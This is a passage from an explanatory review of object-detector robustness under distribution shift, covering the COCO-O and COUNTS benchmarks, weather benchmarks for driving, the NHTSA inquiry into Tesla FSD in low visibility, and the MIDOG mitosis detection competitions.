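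The training data might also limit how much a stronger backbone helps. Software drew some of COUNTS's training boxes, and a stronger backbone may be of little use if those boxes are wrong. Alternatively, the eight training domains, which include snow and paintings, may already be varied enough that a better backbone adds less. These explanations are also untested.

Random variation accounts for some of the smaller differences. The two apparent duplicates in COUNTS differ by 0.6 points on the held-out domains for Faster R-CNN and by 1.1 for RetinaNet, which is as much as most of the swaps change the score. If the unmodified Faster R-CNN's score is really 14.1 instead of 13.5, PVTv2-B2 adds nothing and SABL's gain shrinks to 2.1 points. For both new necks in Faster R-CNN, the published scores on water and dim images also look swapped, possibly through a copying error. They are about 14 on water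 and 11 on dim images, while the unmodified detector scores 10.3 and 14.0. Such an error wouldn't change the averages, but it is another reason not to rely on small differences in COUNTS.

The gain of more than 8 points on COCO-O is much less likely to be noise, and it occurs with both Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. The backbone finding is therefore the better supported of the two for detectors trained on COCO, though it may not hold for other training sets.

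### Is DETR fragile?

On COCO-O, DETR scores about 1.8 points below the fitted line, and Deformable DETR, a version designed to train more easily, scores about 1.5 below. On COUNTS, DETR beats every version of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on the held-out domains. These results conflict less than they seem to, because DETR also has the best validation score of that group. It keeps 48.3% of that score on the held-out domains, almost the same share as the unmodified Faster R-CNN, so it is neither unusually robust nor fragile on COUNTS.

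COCO-O and COUNTS test different shifts, which may partly explain why their results for DETR differ. On COCO-O's weather images, which are real photographs, DETR scores 30.0 to Faster R-CNN's 25.1 and keeps a slightly larger share of its COCO score (71% against 67%). On sketches, cartoons and handmade objects, it scores below Faster R-CNN despite being 4.6 points better on COCO. COUNTS's held-out domains are mostly ordinary photographs, so they would rarely reveal this weakness. The results within COUNTS only partly fit this explanation. DETR keeps a larger share of its score than Faster R-CNN on dim and occluded images, but a slightly smaller share on sky, grass, water and handmade images.

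Mao and colleagues suspect that DETR is weaker because its "object queries" adapt too closely to where objects appear in COCO and how large they are. DETR learns these queries during training, one for each prediction, and only one can match each object. Faster R-CNN uses reference boxes whose sizes and shapes people chose in advance, so the boxes stay the same whatever the training data, and several can match one object during training. Mao and colleagues call the exact reason unsolved. One way to test their explanation would be to change only the matching rule, or only the queries, and retrain.

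Some evidence suggests that the weakness isn't inherent to the DETR design. Both DETR models that fall below the line have ResNet-50 backbones. DINO, a later DETR-type detector, scores 58.5 on COCO and 42.1 on COCO-O with Swin-L, a much larger transformer backbone. This puts it far above the line. But DINO also used additional training data, so this comparison doesn't show whether the backbone or the data made the difference.

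### Changing the training instead

Developers can also make a detector more robust without changing its parts, for instance by using data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to make them more varied. MixUp, for example, blends two training images and keeps the boxes from both. Mao and colleagues retrained YOLOX-S, removing one augmentation at a time. Removing MixUp had the largest effect, lowering the COCO-O score from 19.8 to 17.7. Removing random colour changes lowered it by only 0.3 points. That difference is probably too small to be meaningful, since the same study reports a score of 20.6 for YOLOX-S elsewhere.

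Style transfer had a larger effect. It repaints a training photograph with the colours and textures of another picture but leaves the objects in place, so the original boxes remain valid. A detector trained on such images has to rely less on texture and more on shape. Michaelis and colleagues had proposed it as a defence against computed corruptions. It raised the COCO-O score of the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN from 16.4 to 20.4 and lowered its COCO score by 0.7 points. The gain on COCO-O is almost half that from PVTv2-B2, and the detector runs no slower because only the training changes. However, style transfer often takes its textures from paintings, so COCO-O's painting domain may already be familiar to this detector. Mao and colleagues give only the average over the six domains, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from paintings.

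Adversarial training adds images with small pixel changes that a program has computed to make the detector fail. RobustDet, a method meant to protect detectors from deliberate attacks of this kind, lowered the COCO score of SSD from 42.0 to 31.0 and its COCO-O score from 18.7 to 13.7. SSD keeps about 44% of its COCO score either way, so RobustDet seems to have made it worse in general rather than less robust to natural shifts. (SSD scores only 29.5 on COCO in the main comparison, so the RobustDet results probably use a different version or scoring convention.)

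A detector can learn from adversarial images without losing accuracy on ordinary ones. Det-AdvProp trains on both but keeps separate normalisation statistics (the averages and variances the network uses to rescale its features) for the adversarial images, which stops them from distorting how the network processes ordinary ones. It slightly raised the scores of the one-stage detector EfficientDet-D1, from 40.2 to 40.8 on COCO and from 22.0 to 22.9 on COCO-O.

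Longer training produced no upward trend in robustness, which Mao and colleagues take as a sign that the higher COCO scores from longer training may reflect overfitting to the COCO test set. That conclusion is too strong if effective robustness stayed level, because longer training would then still improve COCO-O scores by as much as the COCO gain predicts. By their formula, a 2-point gain on COCO would come with a 0.9-point gain on COCO-O. Training on images resized to several scales helped slightly more than predicted, raising effective robustness by 0.26 points for Faster R-CNN and 0.43 for RetinaNet.

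Training may matter as much as the type of backbone. The convolutional detector YOLOX-X, a larger version of YOLOX-S, scores 51.1 on COCO and 30.3 on COCO-O. A Cascade Mask R-CNN with the transformer backbone Swin-B scores 51.9 on COCO but only 25.5 on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues list neither as using additional training data. The heavy augmentation used to train the YOLOX series may explain YOLOX-X's higher COCO-O score, but the two detectors also differ in nearly every other part.

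A more recent augmentation experiment targets a detector's dependence on context. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO model on COCO plus about 11,000 training images edited in the same ways as their benchmark images. They tried five versions. On unedited test images, all five raised average precision (at an IoU threshold of 0.50) by 1.1% to 2.6% and reduced missed objects by 9% to 21%. The retrained detectors also produced 22% to 36% more boxes, which may explain some of the reduction in misses, but the higher average precision suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. All five versions also did better on edited images, but since they had trained on such edits, this is little evidence of how they would perform under unfamiliar shifts such as sketches.

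### Do the older rankings still hold?

Most of the detectors in these comparisons are several years old. The largest recent comparison, DetecBench, is the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*. It includes newer DETR models but tests only synthetic corruptions. It ranks detectors mainly by their lowest mAP on any corruption at the third of five strengths. By this measure, detectors with transformer backbones clearly do better than those with convolutional ones, as in the COCO-O results. The exception is ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone that does about as well as the transformers. This suggests that transformers may not be necessary, and that other features of modern backbones, or their training, could explain the better results.

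DetecBench also supports the idea that DETR's weakness depends on the backbone. DINO and DDQ-DETR, both DETR-type detectors, do relatively well with Swin-L, Swin-B or ConvNeXt-B but very poorly with ResNet-50. The number of parameters is only moderately related to robustness. A drawback of the worst-case measure is that a few corruptions, such as simulated motion blur and 3D fog, can determine a detector's result, because nearly all detectors fail almost completely on them. The study reports similar findings when it averages over all the corruptions.

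For natural shifts, the newer evidence is thinner. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) includes COCO-O scores for Faster R-CNN and two real-time detectors, YOLOv8x and the DETR-type RT-DETRx. Averaging its scores over the six domains gives these results:

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0 | 10.5 | 61% |
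| YOLOv8x | 49.9 | 27.1 | 46% |
| RT-DETRx | 44.9 | 27.6 | 39% |

RT-DETRx loses the smallest share, the opposite of what the older DETR results would suggest. But the experiment was designed to measure how well detectors estimate their own uncertainty, so all three had extra layers that randomly switch off parts of the network, and their outputs were averaged over several passes. The evaluation also discarded boxes below a confidence cut-off, which lowers mAP, possibly by different amounts for different detectors. These scores are therefore not comparable with those of Mao and colleagues, and the three detectors could rank differently in an ordinary test.

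All five detectors that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested lost about half of their score on COCO-O, so these results don't confirm a lead for DETR-type models either. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, Faster R-CNN lost 56% and Deformable DETR 58%. Results for detectors with the same name therefore differ between studies, perhaps because of different weights or scoring conventions.

Neither of these 2026 comparisons finds DETR-type detectors more fragile than Faster R-CNN under natural shifts, so the 2023 warning about them shouldn't be applied to current models. The comparisons also don't show that the DETR design makes a detector more robust, because the detectors differ in backbone and training too. To isolate the effect of the design, a study would have to train a DETR-type detector and a YOLO detector with the same backbone, augmentation and data, and repeat each run several times.

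## What happens to detectors for driving

A car's detector has to work at night and in bad weather, even if its developers trained it mostly on clear days. Wu and Deng (2022), in *Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene via Cyclic-Disentangled Self-Distillation*, introduced the task that much of the research on this problem now uses. They train a detector on one domain, street images from clear days, and test it on four others: clear nights, rainy dusks, rainy nights and foggy days.

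### From clear days to night, rain and fog

*GIFT* (2026) proposes one of the newest methods for this task and compares many earlier ones. The scores below are mAP at a single IoU threshold of 0.50, so they are higher than they would be under COCO's ten thresholds. The last column is the average score over the four test conditions as a share of the clear-day score.

| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day | Average of the four | Share kept |
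|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Faster R-CNN | 56.2 | 35.8 | 28.0 | 14.2 | 33.5 | 27.9 | 50% |
| Wu and Deng (2022) | 56.1 | 36.6 | 28.2 | 16.6 | 33.5 | 28.7 | 51% |
| CLIP the Gap (2023) | 52.5 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 38.5 | 31.6 | 60% |
| Unbiased Faster R-CNN (2024) | 58.6 | 40.8 | 33.2 | 19.2 | 39.6 | 33.2 | 57% |
| Cauvis (2025) | 72.2 | 58.3 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 52.3 | 54.1 | 75% |
| GIFT (2026) | 73.9 | 61.7 | 64.4 | 47.1 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 77% |

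The plain Faster R-CNN loses half its score on average and three quarters of it on rainy nights. Wu and Deng's method barely helps in this comparison, adding 2.4 points on rainy nights and less than a point elsewhere. Their abstract reports a gain of 3% over "baselines" on clear nights, but here the method is only 0.8 points ahead of the plain detector. The size of such small gains depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In fog, for example, the plain Faster R-CNN scores 32.0 in *Prompt-Driven Dynamic Object-Centric Learning for Single Domain Generalization* (2024) and 33.5 in *GIFT*, so Wu and Deng's 33.5 is either a gain of 1.5 points or no gain.

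CLIP the Gap gains 3.7 points on average across the four test conditions but loses 3.7 on clear days. This makes it look more robust by "share kept" than the detector in *Unbiased Faster R-CNN for Single-source Domain Generalized Object Detection* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), even though that detector scores higher in all five conditions.

Progress on rainy nights was slow for several years. STAR, the method in *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (2025), reached 21.0, only 2.3 points more than CLIP the Gap. Scores then more than doubled with Cauvis, which *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) introduced. Cauvis and GIFT both use DINOv2, a large vision transformer that its developers pre-trained on a very large collection of images without labels. (DINOv2 is a backbone and has nothing to do with DINO, the DETR-type detector,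 although some of the experiments below combine the two.)

### How the methods work

Wu and Deng try to separate the features that describe an object from those that describe the conditions. One module repeatedly extracts the features that should stay the same across domains. These serve as a "teacher" that the rest of the detector is trained to match. The method needs no domain labels, but this is also its likely weakness. If every training image shows a clear day, the data don't show which features would change in fog, so the module can only estimate them from the variation among clear days.

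CLIP the Gap supplies the missing information in words, using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The difference between CLIP's representations of, say, a clear day and a rainy night gives a direction in which to shift the detector's image features during training. This trains the detector on an approximation of rain without any rainy images, but its developers have to know which conditions to name. *Object Style Diffusion for Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an image generator to make new training pictures that keep the original content and vary its style.

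GIFT starts with a backbone that may already have features useful in bad weather and is designed to preserve them. Ordinary fine-tuning can change the backbone's weights in any way that lowers the error on clear-day images, which might destroy features useful in fog. GIFT mostly restricts these changes to rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles.

The building block is a Householder reflection, which mirrors vectors using the matrix

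*H* = *I* − 2*vv*<sup>T</sup>

where *I* is the identity matrix and *v* is a vector of length 1. In two dimensions, *v* = (1, 0) turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4) and (1, 2) into (−1, 2). The lengths stay the same, and so does the inner product, which is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11 before and (−3) × (−1) + 4 × 2 = 11 after. The angle between the two vectors is therefore unchanged too.

1. For each weight matrix *W* in the attention layers of the last 16 transformer blocks, training learns six such vectors. Multiplying the six reflections together gives a matrix *R*, and *RW* is the transformed version of *W*.
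2. A learned gate decides how much of the change, *RW* − *W*, to apply to each output channel.
3. A second set of learned numbers makes individual channels stronger or weaker, to suit the detection task.

The second and third steps change lengths and angles, so GIFT preserves the original geometry only approximately, as the paper acknowledges. Training adjusts 0.52 million parameters in the backbone, less than 1% of its size.

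### How much of the gain comes from the method

With a DETR-type head instead of Faster R-CNN's, GIFT averages 59.4 over the four test conditions. DINOv2 with the same head and no fine-tuning of the backbone averages 54.1. The best GIFT detector scores 31.5 points higher than the plain Faster R-CNN, but about 26 of those points therefore come from the new backbone and head, and only about 5 from the method. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with few extra weights, reaches 54.9, so restricting the changes seems to help.

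It is less clear whether GIFT makes a detector more robust or just better in general. The paper doesn't give the unmodified backbone's clear-day score on the weather benchmark, but it does give the backbone's score on uncorrupted images for Cityscapes-C, which applies 15 computer-generated corruptions to German street photographs. All three detectors in the Cityscapes-C test have a Faster R-CNN head.

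| Detector | Clean images | Corrupted images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Faster R-CNN | 42.2 | 15.4 | 36% |
| Unmodified DINOv2 backbone | 44.0 | 29.3 | 67% |
| GIFT | 62.7 | 43.5 | 69% |

Replacing the backbone nearly doubles the score on corrupted images but adds only 1.8 points on clean ones. GIFT then raises both scores by a lot, and the share of the clean score kept on corrupted images hardly changes. The 14 extra points on corrupted images are still useful. But if preserving the geometry mainly helped by protecting against shifts, we would expect that share to increase more.

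Another problem is how the settings were chosen. The paper shows how the number of reflections and the number of trainable blocks affect the average score in the four test conditions, and states that the defaults of 6 and 16 are "based on these observations". This is hard to reconcile with a footnote stating that all configurations were fixed in advance and used no target-domain data. If the test conditions did influence the settings, they were not completely unseen, and the scores are probably a little too high. The effect may be small, since performance levels off around the chosen values.

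Speed also matters for driving. GIFT processes 5.2 images per second on a powerful desktop graphics card, so a car at 100 km/h would travel more than 5 metres between processed images. *RT-SDGOD* (2026) tests faster detectors in the same five conditions. Its method averages 54.4 across all five, including clear days, compared with 51.9 for RF-DETR-L, the detector it builds on, and 62.7 for GIFT's best version. It improves on RF-DETR-L by 5.5 points on rainy nights, 3.6 at rainy dusk, 1.7 in fog and 1.6 on clear nights. These gains account for nearly all of the rise in the average, so the clear-day score must have stayed about the same. This is better evidence of robustness than GIFT's results on Cityscapes-C, because the improvement came almost entirely in unfamiliar conditions.

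### Rendered rain and real darkness

Much of the weather in this benchmark is artificial. Vidit, Engilberge and Salzmann, who developed CLIP the Gap, describe its rainy images as rendered and some of its foggy images as synthetic. The streets and cars in these pictures are real, but a computer added the rain. Of the four test conditions, only the clear night is then an entirely natural shift. (Several papers call it "night-sunny", a label that comes from combining a time of day with a type of weather.)

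This matters most for the benchmark's most striking result, that the plain Faster R-CNN scores 35.8 on clear nights and 14.2 on rainy ones. The 21.6-point difference could come from rain itself or from how this benchmark renders it. Real rain also makes the road reflect headlights and leaves drops on the lens, which a renderer may omit or get wrong, so real rainy nights could be either harder or easier. A method's 5-point gain on rendered rain therefore doesn't show that it would improve on real rain. Testing the same detectors on real rainy recordings would be a fairly easy check, since BDD100K contains some, and Michaelis and colleagues used it for such a test in 2019.

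The plain Faster R-CNN does better in fog than at rainy dusk (33.5 against 28.0), while GIFT does much worse in fog (54.9 against 64.4). This may be because the clear-day images come from BDD100K, while the foggy ones come from other datasets, with different cameras, cities and annotators. A better backbone can't be expected to correct for differences in how annotators draw boxes. The comparison doesn't include a detector trained on foggy images, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from fog hiding distant objects.

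Such a reference should be easy to get for clear nights. Vidit and colleagues count about 26,000 clear-night images in the benchmark, more than the roughly 19,000 daytime images it uses for training. Researchers could train a second Faster R-CNN on 19,000 of the night images and test it on the rest, as long as no drive had images in both sets.

### Other streets and other cameras

A car sold in another country faces different streets, vehicles and road users, even in perfect weather. Zhang and colleagues tested how well Faster R-CNN detects pedestrians on European streets. Its miss rate was nearly twice as high when it was trained on three other datasets as when it was trained on the dataset used for testing, though differences in labelling may explain part of this gap.

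Wang, Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison for 3D detectors in *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020). These detectors work mainly from laser scans and draw a three-dimensional box around each car. For each of five driving datasets, including KITTI from Germany and the mostly American Waymo and nuScenes, the study compared detectors trained on that dataset with detectors trained on another. The detectors trained elsewhere lost accuracy mainly because cars differ in size between countries. A simple correction for average car size recovered much of the loss.

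Small errors in size matter because overlap in three dimensions is a strict test. If a detector places a box perfectly but makes it 12% too small in each dimension, the box fills only 0.88³ = 68% of the true one. Under the common threshold of 0.70, the box counts as a false alarm and the car as missed. Yet the detector has found the car, and a planner that keeps a few metres of distance would probably manage well with the smaller box, so a large drop on such a benchmark can overstate the danger.

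### Pedestrians and other classes

The weather benchmark has seven classes: bus, bike, car, motorcycle, person, rider and truck. A detector that lost 14 points on the person class and none on the other six would drop by only 2 points overall.

The fog scores below come from *Prompt-Driven Dynamic Object-Centric Learning for Single Domain Generalization*, and the rainy dusk scores come from *CD-FKD* (2026). The two methods are identified by their overall scores of 28.2 and 32.3.

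| Condition | Detector | Car | Person | Rider | Motorcycle | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy day | Plain Faster R-CNN | 49.7 | 33.2 | 35.5 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
| Rainy dusk | Wu and Deng | 50.9 | 19.7 | 16.3 | 13.4 | 28.2 |
| Rainy dusk | CLIP the Gap | 60.7 | 26.8 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 32.3 |

At rainy dusk, both detectors score less than half as high on pedestrians as on cars, and even lower on riders and motorcycles, so they are least reliable at finding the people who have little protection in a collision. In the same conditions, CLIP the Gap scores 7.1 points higher on pedestrians than Wu and Deng's method. In fog, it scores 39.0 on pedestrians, 5.8 points higher than the plain Faster R-CNN.

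These figures don't show whether bad weather harms the detection of pedestrians more than that of cars. Pedestrians are smaller and often partly hidden, so they are probably harder to detect on clear days as well. Finding out which class loses more requires comparing each class's bad-weather score with its clear-day score.

Newer methods do much better, at least on vehicles. On rainy nights, Cauvis scores 69.5 for cars and 59.6 for trucks. If these scores belong to its version with a DETR-type head, which averages 47.6 in that condition, the other five classes, including pedestrians, average about 41. This average is twice what most earlier methods scored over all the classes, but far below the score for cars.

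### From a lower score to a crash

A benchmark counts errors in separate images, while a car sees each pedestrian many times. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for ten frames, and the car reacts if its detector finds her in at least one of them. On a clear day the detector finds her in any given frame with a probability of 0.50, and in fog with a probability of 0.25. The benchmark would show the same halving of recall in both of the following cases:

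- If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of missing her in all ten is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%, on a clear day and 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 5.6%, in fog. The risk is 58 times higher.
- If the errors are completely linked, so that the detector finds her either in every frame or in none, the chance of missing her rises from 50% to 75%. The risk is 1.5 times higher, but it is very high in both conditions.

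Real errors fall between these two cases. Fog that hides a pedestrian in one frame will usually hide her in the next, so video helps less than in the first case. Real systems also tend to require several detections before they brake, which reduces false alarms but delays the reaction. We can't tell from single-image scores which case is closer to the truth, so we can't convert them into a crash rate.

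The distance at which a detector first finds a pedestrian also matters. A car travelling at 100 km/h that reacts within half a second and brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 69 metres to stop. If fog reduces the detection distance from 120 metres to 80, the car still stops in time. If the distance falls to 60 metres, the car hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h. Average precision gives a missed pedestrian the same weight at 60 metres as at 200, so a detector that misses only distant people can have the same score as one that misses nearby people.

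Confusion between classes also has uneven consequences. *CD-FKD* reports that fog makes detectors confuse buses with trucks and bicycles with motorcycles. Under mAP, a bus labelled "truck" counts as both a missed bus and a false truck, but the car should brake for it either way. A false pedestrian on an empty motorway could be more dangerous, because a sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision.

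Other parts of the car can make up for a weak detector or make its errors worse. Radar can detect a vehicle ahead in fog that a camera can't see through, and a map can show a junction before any sensor reaches it. A car that relies on cameras alone has fewer ways to compensate. But a planner that acts on a confident but wrong detection from a single bad image can cause an unnecessary manoeuvre. Whether a given drop in mAP matters therefore depends on the car, and the only way to find out is to test the complete system.

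### The US inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance

A US safety investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, shows how some of these failures can combine on real roads. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. It uses only cameras, whereas other makers add radar or lidar (laser scanning), as Newsday notes. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver.

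The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began its inquiry in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the car struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto says is required before it can pursue a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes and planned to examine six more incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 3,203,754 vehicles. This figure counts cars that have the system, whether or not they are defective.

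#### What the agency has reported about detection

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. It found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". These are different failures, since a car must have detected a vehicle before it can lose track of it. Both concern the output of the whole perception system, which uses video, so they don't show how well its detector works on single images.

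The findings also can't provide a miss rate, because nobody has published how often FSD drove through fog or glare without a crash, or how often it loses vehicles in clear conditions. The count of nine incidents may be too low, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA says only that the incidents "raise concerns", and the defect is still alleged.

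NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 requests sent to Tesla in July, asks for data that would show much more about detection. It asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses by the software that recognises poor visibility, and for the number of images with fog, glare or dust used to train that software. Another request covers what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether those changes led to more missed detections. Detection distances would be easier to relate to crashes than mAP is, because engineers can compare them directly with stopping distances.

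#### What it has reported about the whole system

The alleged defect is that FSD's degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, not that FSD fails to see through fog. A camera system that can't detect a stopped car in fog might still be reasonably safe if it warned an attentive driver of this ten seconds earlier. It might even be safer than a system with a better detector that gives no warning when the detector fails. Benchmarks such as Wu and Deng's test only whether a detector finds the objects, not whether it can identify when it is unable to find them.

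According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. In its letter, the agency asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in a 2024 update. It also asks whether public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, such as the claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", imply more ability than the system has. These questions are about warnings and drivers' expectations, which a detector's benchmark score in fog does not measure.

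Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the individual crashes, driver alerts and false braking. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the inquiry as an engineering analysis.

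The inquiry and the weather benchmark cover largely different conditions. NHTSA uses "reduced visibility" to mean circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne dust or light shining into the camera. According to the July letter, wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. Three of the benchmark's four test conditions involve night or rain. Fog is the only clear overlap, and some of the benchmark's fog is synthetic. None of the test conditions is designed to test sun glare or dust, so a detector could lead the benchmark without being tested on two of the three conditions that prompted the investigation.

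## What happens to detectors for medical images

Developers usually train a medical detector on images from one or a few hospitals and then offer it to other hospitals, but few check how well it works there. *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography* (Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, of which fewer than 6% tested the software on outside data. Competitions provide some of this testing. In the best of them, the organisers keep the test images secret and run each team's detector themselves.

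### Why hospitals' images differ

Some causes of distribution shift in medical images are technical. Pathologists colour thin slices of tissue with dyes to make the cells visible, and the shades depend on the laboratory's procedure. Two scanners can also give the same slide different colours and a different depth of focus. In breast X-rays, the contrast between glandular and fatty tissue varies with the maker of the machine.

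Patients also differ in breast density. Dense tissue can hide a tumour or look like one, and Garrucho and colleagues note that it lowers the overall sensitivity of mammography by more than 20%. The share of a detector's marks that are false also depends on how common the disease is. A screening programme mostly sees healthy people, so even a detector that makes few false marks per image may produce more false marks than true ones, like the bicycle detector in a city with few bicycles.

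Experts also disagree about the right answer far more than people do about dogs or buses. In one of the datasets below, two pathologists who judged the same cells reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels can matter more than images. Garrucho and colleagues cite a study of chest X-ray classifiers which found that differences in labelling between institutions caused much more error than differences in the images. (They use "label shift" for differences between annotators, not for changes in class frequency.)

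### F1 and false marks per image

Medical competitions often replace mAP with measures closer to clinical use. For counting cells, the exact box hardly matters, so a mark counts as correct if it lies close enough to the centre of a true cell. The F1 score then combines precision and recall at one confidence cut-off, which each team chooses in advance:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

If a slide has 40 dividing cells and a detector makes 42 marks, 30 of them correct, there are 30 true positives, 10 false negatives and 12 false positives. The F1 is 60/82, or 0.73. Organisers usually add up the counts over all images before calculating F1, because if they scored each slide separately, missing the only dividing cell on a slide would lower that slide's score from 1 to 0.

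The other common measure is sensitivity (another name for recall) at a given number of false marks per image. Lowering the cut-off traces the FROC curve, which shows how many more true objects a detector finds for each additional false mark. A radiologist who tolerates one false mark per image can read off the sensitivity at that point.

The two measures can rank detectors very differently. In the 2025 competition on dividing cells, the winner by F1 came 12th of 14 by the area under the FROC curve between 0 and 8 false marks per image. Its average sensitivity over that range was 52%, against 67% for the best entry. The winner may have discarded its less confident marks before submitting, which doesn't lower F1 but stops the FROC curve from rising.

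### Dividing cells in tissue slides

Pathologists count dividing cells, or mitotic figures, to help judge how aggressive a tumour is. They usually count them in a hotspot, an area of about 2 square millimetres where division looks most frequent. The MIDOG ("mitosis domain generalization") competitions test whether detectors can find these cells on unfamiliar slides.

#### Scanners (2021)

*Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022) describes the first competition, whose design separates the effect of the scanner from other differences unusually well. All 300 breast cancer cases came from one Dutch hospital, and the organisers assigned them to scanners at random, so staining, patients and annotators should be about the same for every scanner. The training set had 50 cases from each of four scanners, with no labels for those from scanner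 D. The final test set had 20 cases each from scanners A and D and from two new scanners, E and F.

The table gives F1 scores. The first two rows show the same RetinaNet without and with domain-adversarial training, which penalises the network for learning features that reveal which scanner produced an image.

| Detector | Overall | A (labelled in training) | D (unlabelled in training) | E (new) | F (new) |
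|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.700 | 0.657 | 0.606 |
| With domain-adversarial training | 0.718 | 0.791 | 0.708 | 0.718 | 0.593 |
| Winner | 0.748 | 0.793 | 0.728 | 0.781 | 0.634 |

The plain baseline loses only 0.03 on scanner E and 0.08 on scanner F compared with scanner A. With 20 cases per scanner, either loss could be noise, because the baseline's 95% interval on scanner A runs from 0.650 to 0.812. Four of the published scores for single scanners also lie outside their own intervals, so small differences in this table mean little.

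The winning detector does almost as well on scanner E as on scanner A but much worse on scanner F. Both E and F were new to it, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the drop. No team exceeded 0.690 on F. Aubreville and colleagues suggest that F's image quality may make the cells harder to see, or that the experts may have labelled its images less reliably because they weren't used to them. The hospital also scanned every slide on scanner A, so a cleaner test would be to run one detector on both scans of the same 20 cases. The tissue would be the same, so any difference in score would come from the scanner.

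#### Tumours, species and laboratories (2022)

The second competition changed much more at once. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023) reports results on ten tumour types from humans, dogs and cats, with ten cases of each type. The training set had 405 cases from six groups, one of them unlabelled. The organisers supplied two similar RetinaNets for comparison, one trained only on the human breast cancer slides from 2021 and the other on all six groups with random changes to the stain colours.

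| Test tumour | Laboratory | Trained on breast cancer only | Trained on six groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human melanoma | Utrecht | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Human colon cancer | Utrecht | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Human bladder cancer | Erlangen | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Human meningioma | Erlangen | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Human astrocytoma | Erlangen | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Dog mast cell tumour | Berlin | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
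| Dog breast cancer | Vienna | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Dog hemangiosarcoma | Vienna | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Cat soft tissue sarcoma | Vienna | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Cat lymphoma | Vienna | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| All | | 0.513 | 0.714 | 0.764 |

The breast-only detector does surprisingly well on human colon and bladder cancer but fails on breast cancer in dogs. It falls furthest behind the broader detector on four tumours, all on slides from Vienna, where the gap averages 0.42, compared with 0.05 on the other six tumours. The type of tumour therefore seems to matter less than the laboratory or the species. The Berlin tumour also comes from dogs but has a gap of only 0.12, which suggests that the laboratory, for example its staining, is a more likely cause than the species. The scanner model is a less likely cause, since the bladder slides were scanned with the same model as the Vienna slides.

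This also changes what the jump from 0.513 to 0.714 means. The broader detector wasn't trained on those four tumours, but its training set included similar slides, from two other dog tumours from the Vienna laboratory, scanned on the same scanner model. A hospital whose laboratory contributed nothing to the training set can't count on the same improvement.

Most of the breast-only detector's loss on the Vienna slides must come from the shift, because the broader detector scores 0.66 to 0.77 on the same images with the same labels. Difficulty probably explains more of the low scores on astrocytoma, where both RetinaNets do badly and even the winner reaches only 0.65. But the astrocytoma slides came from a laboratory and a scanner that were missing from the training set, and with only ten cases the uncertainty is large.

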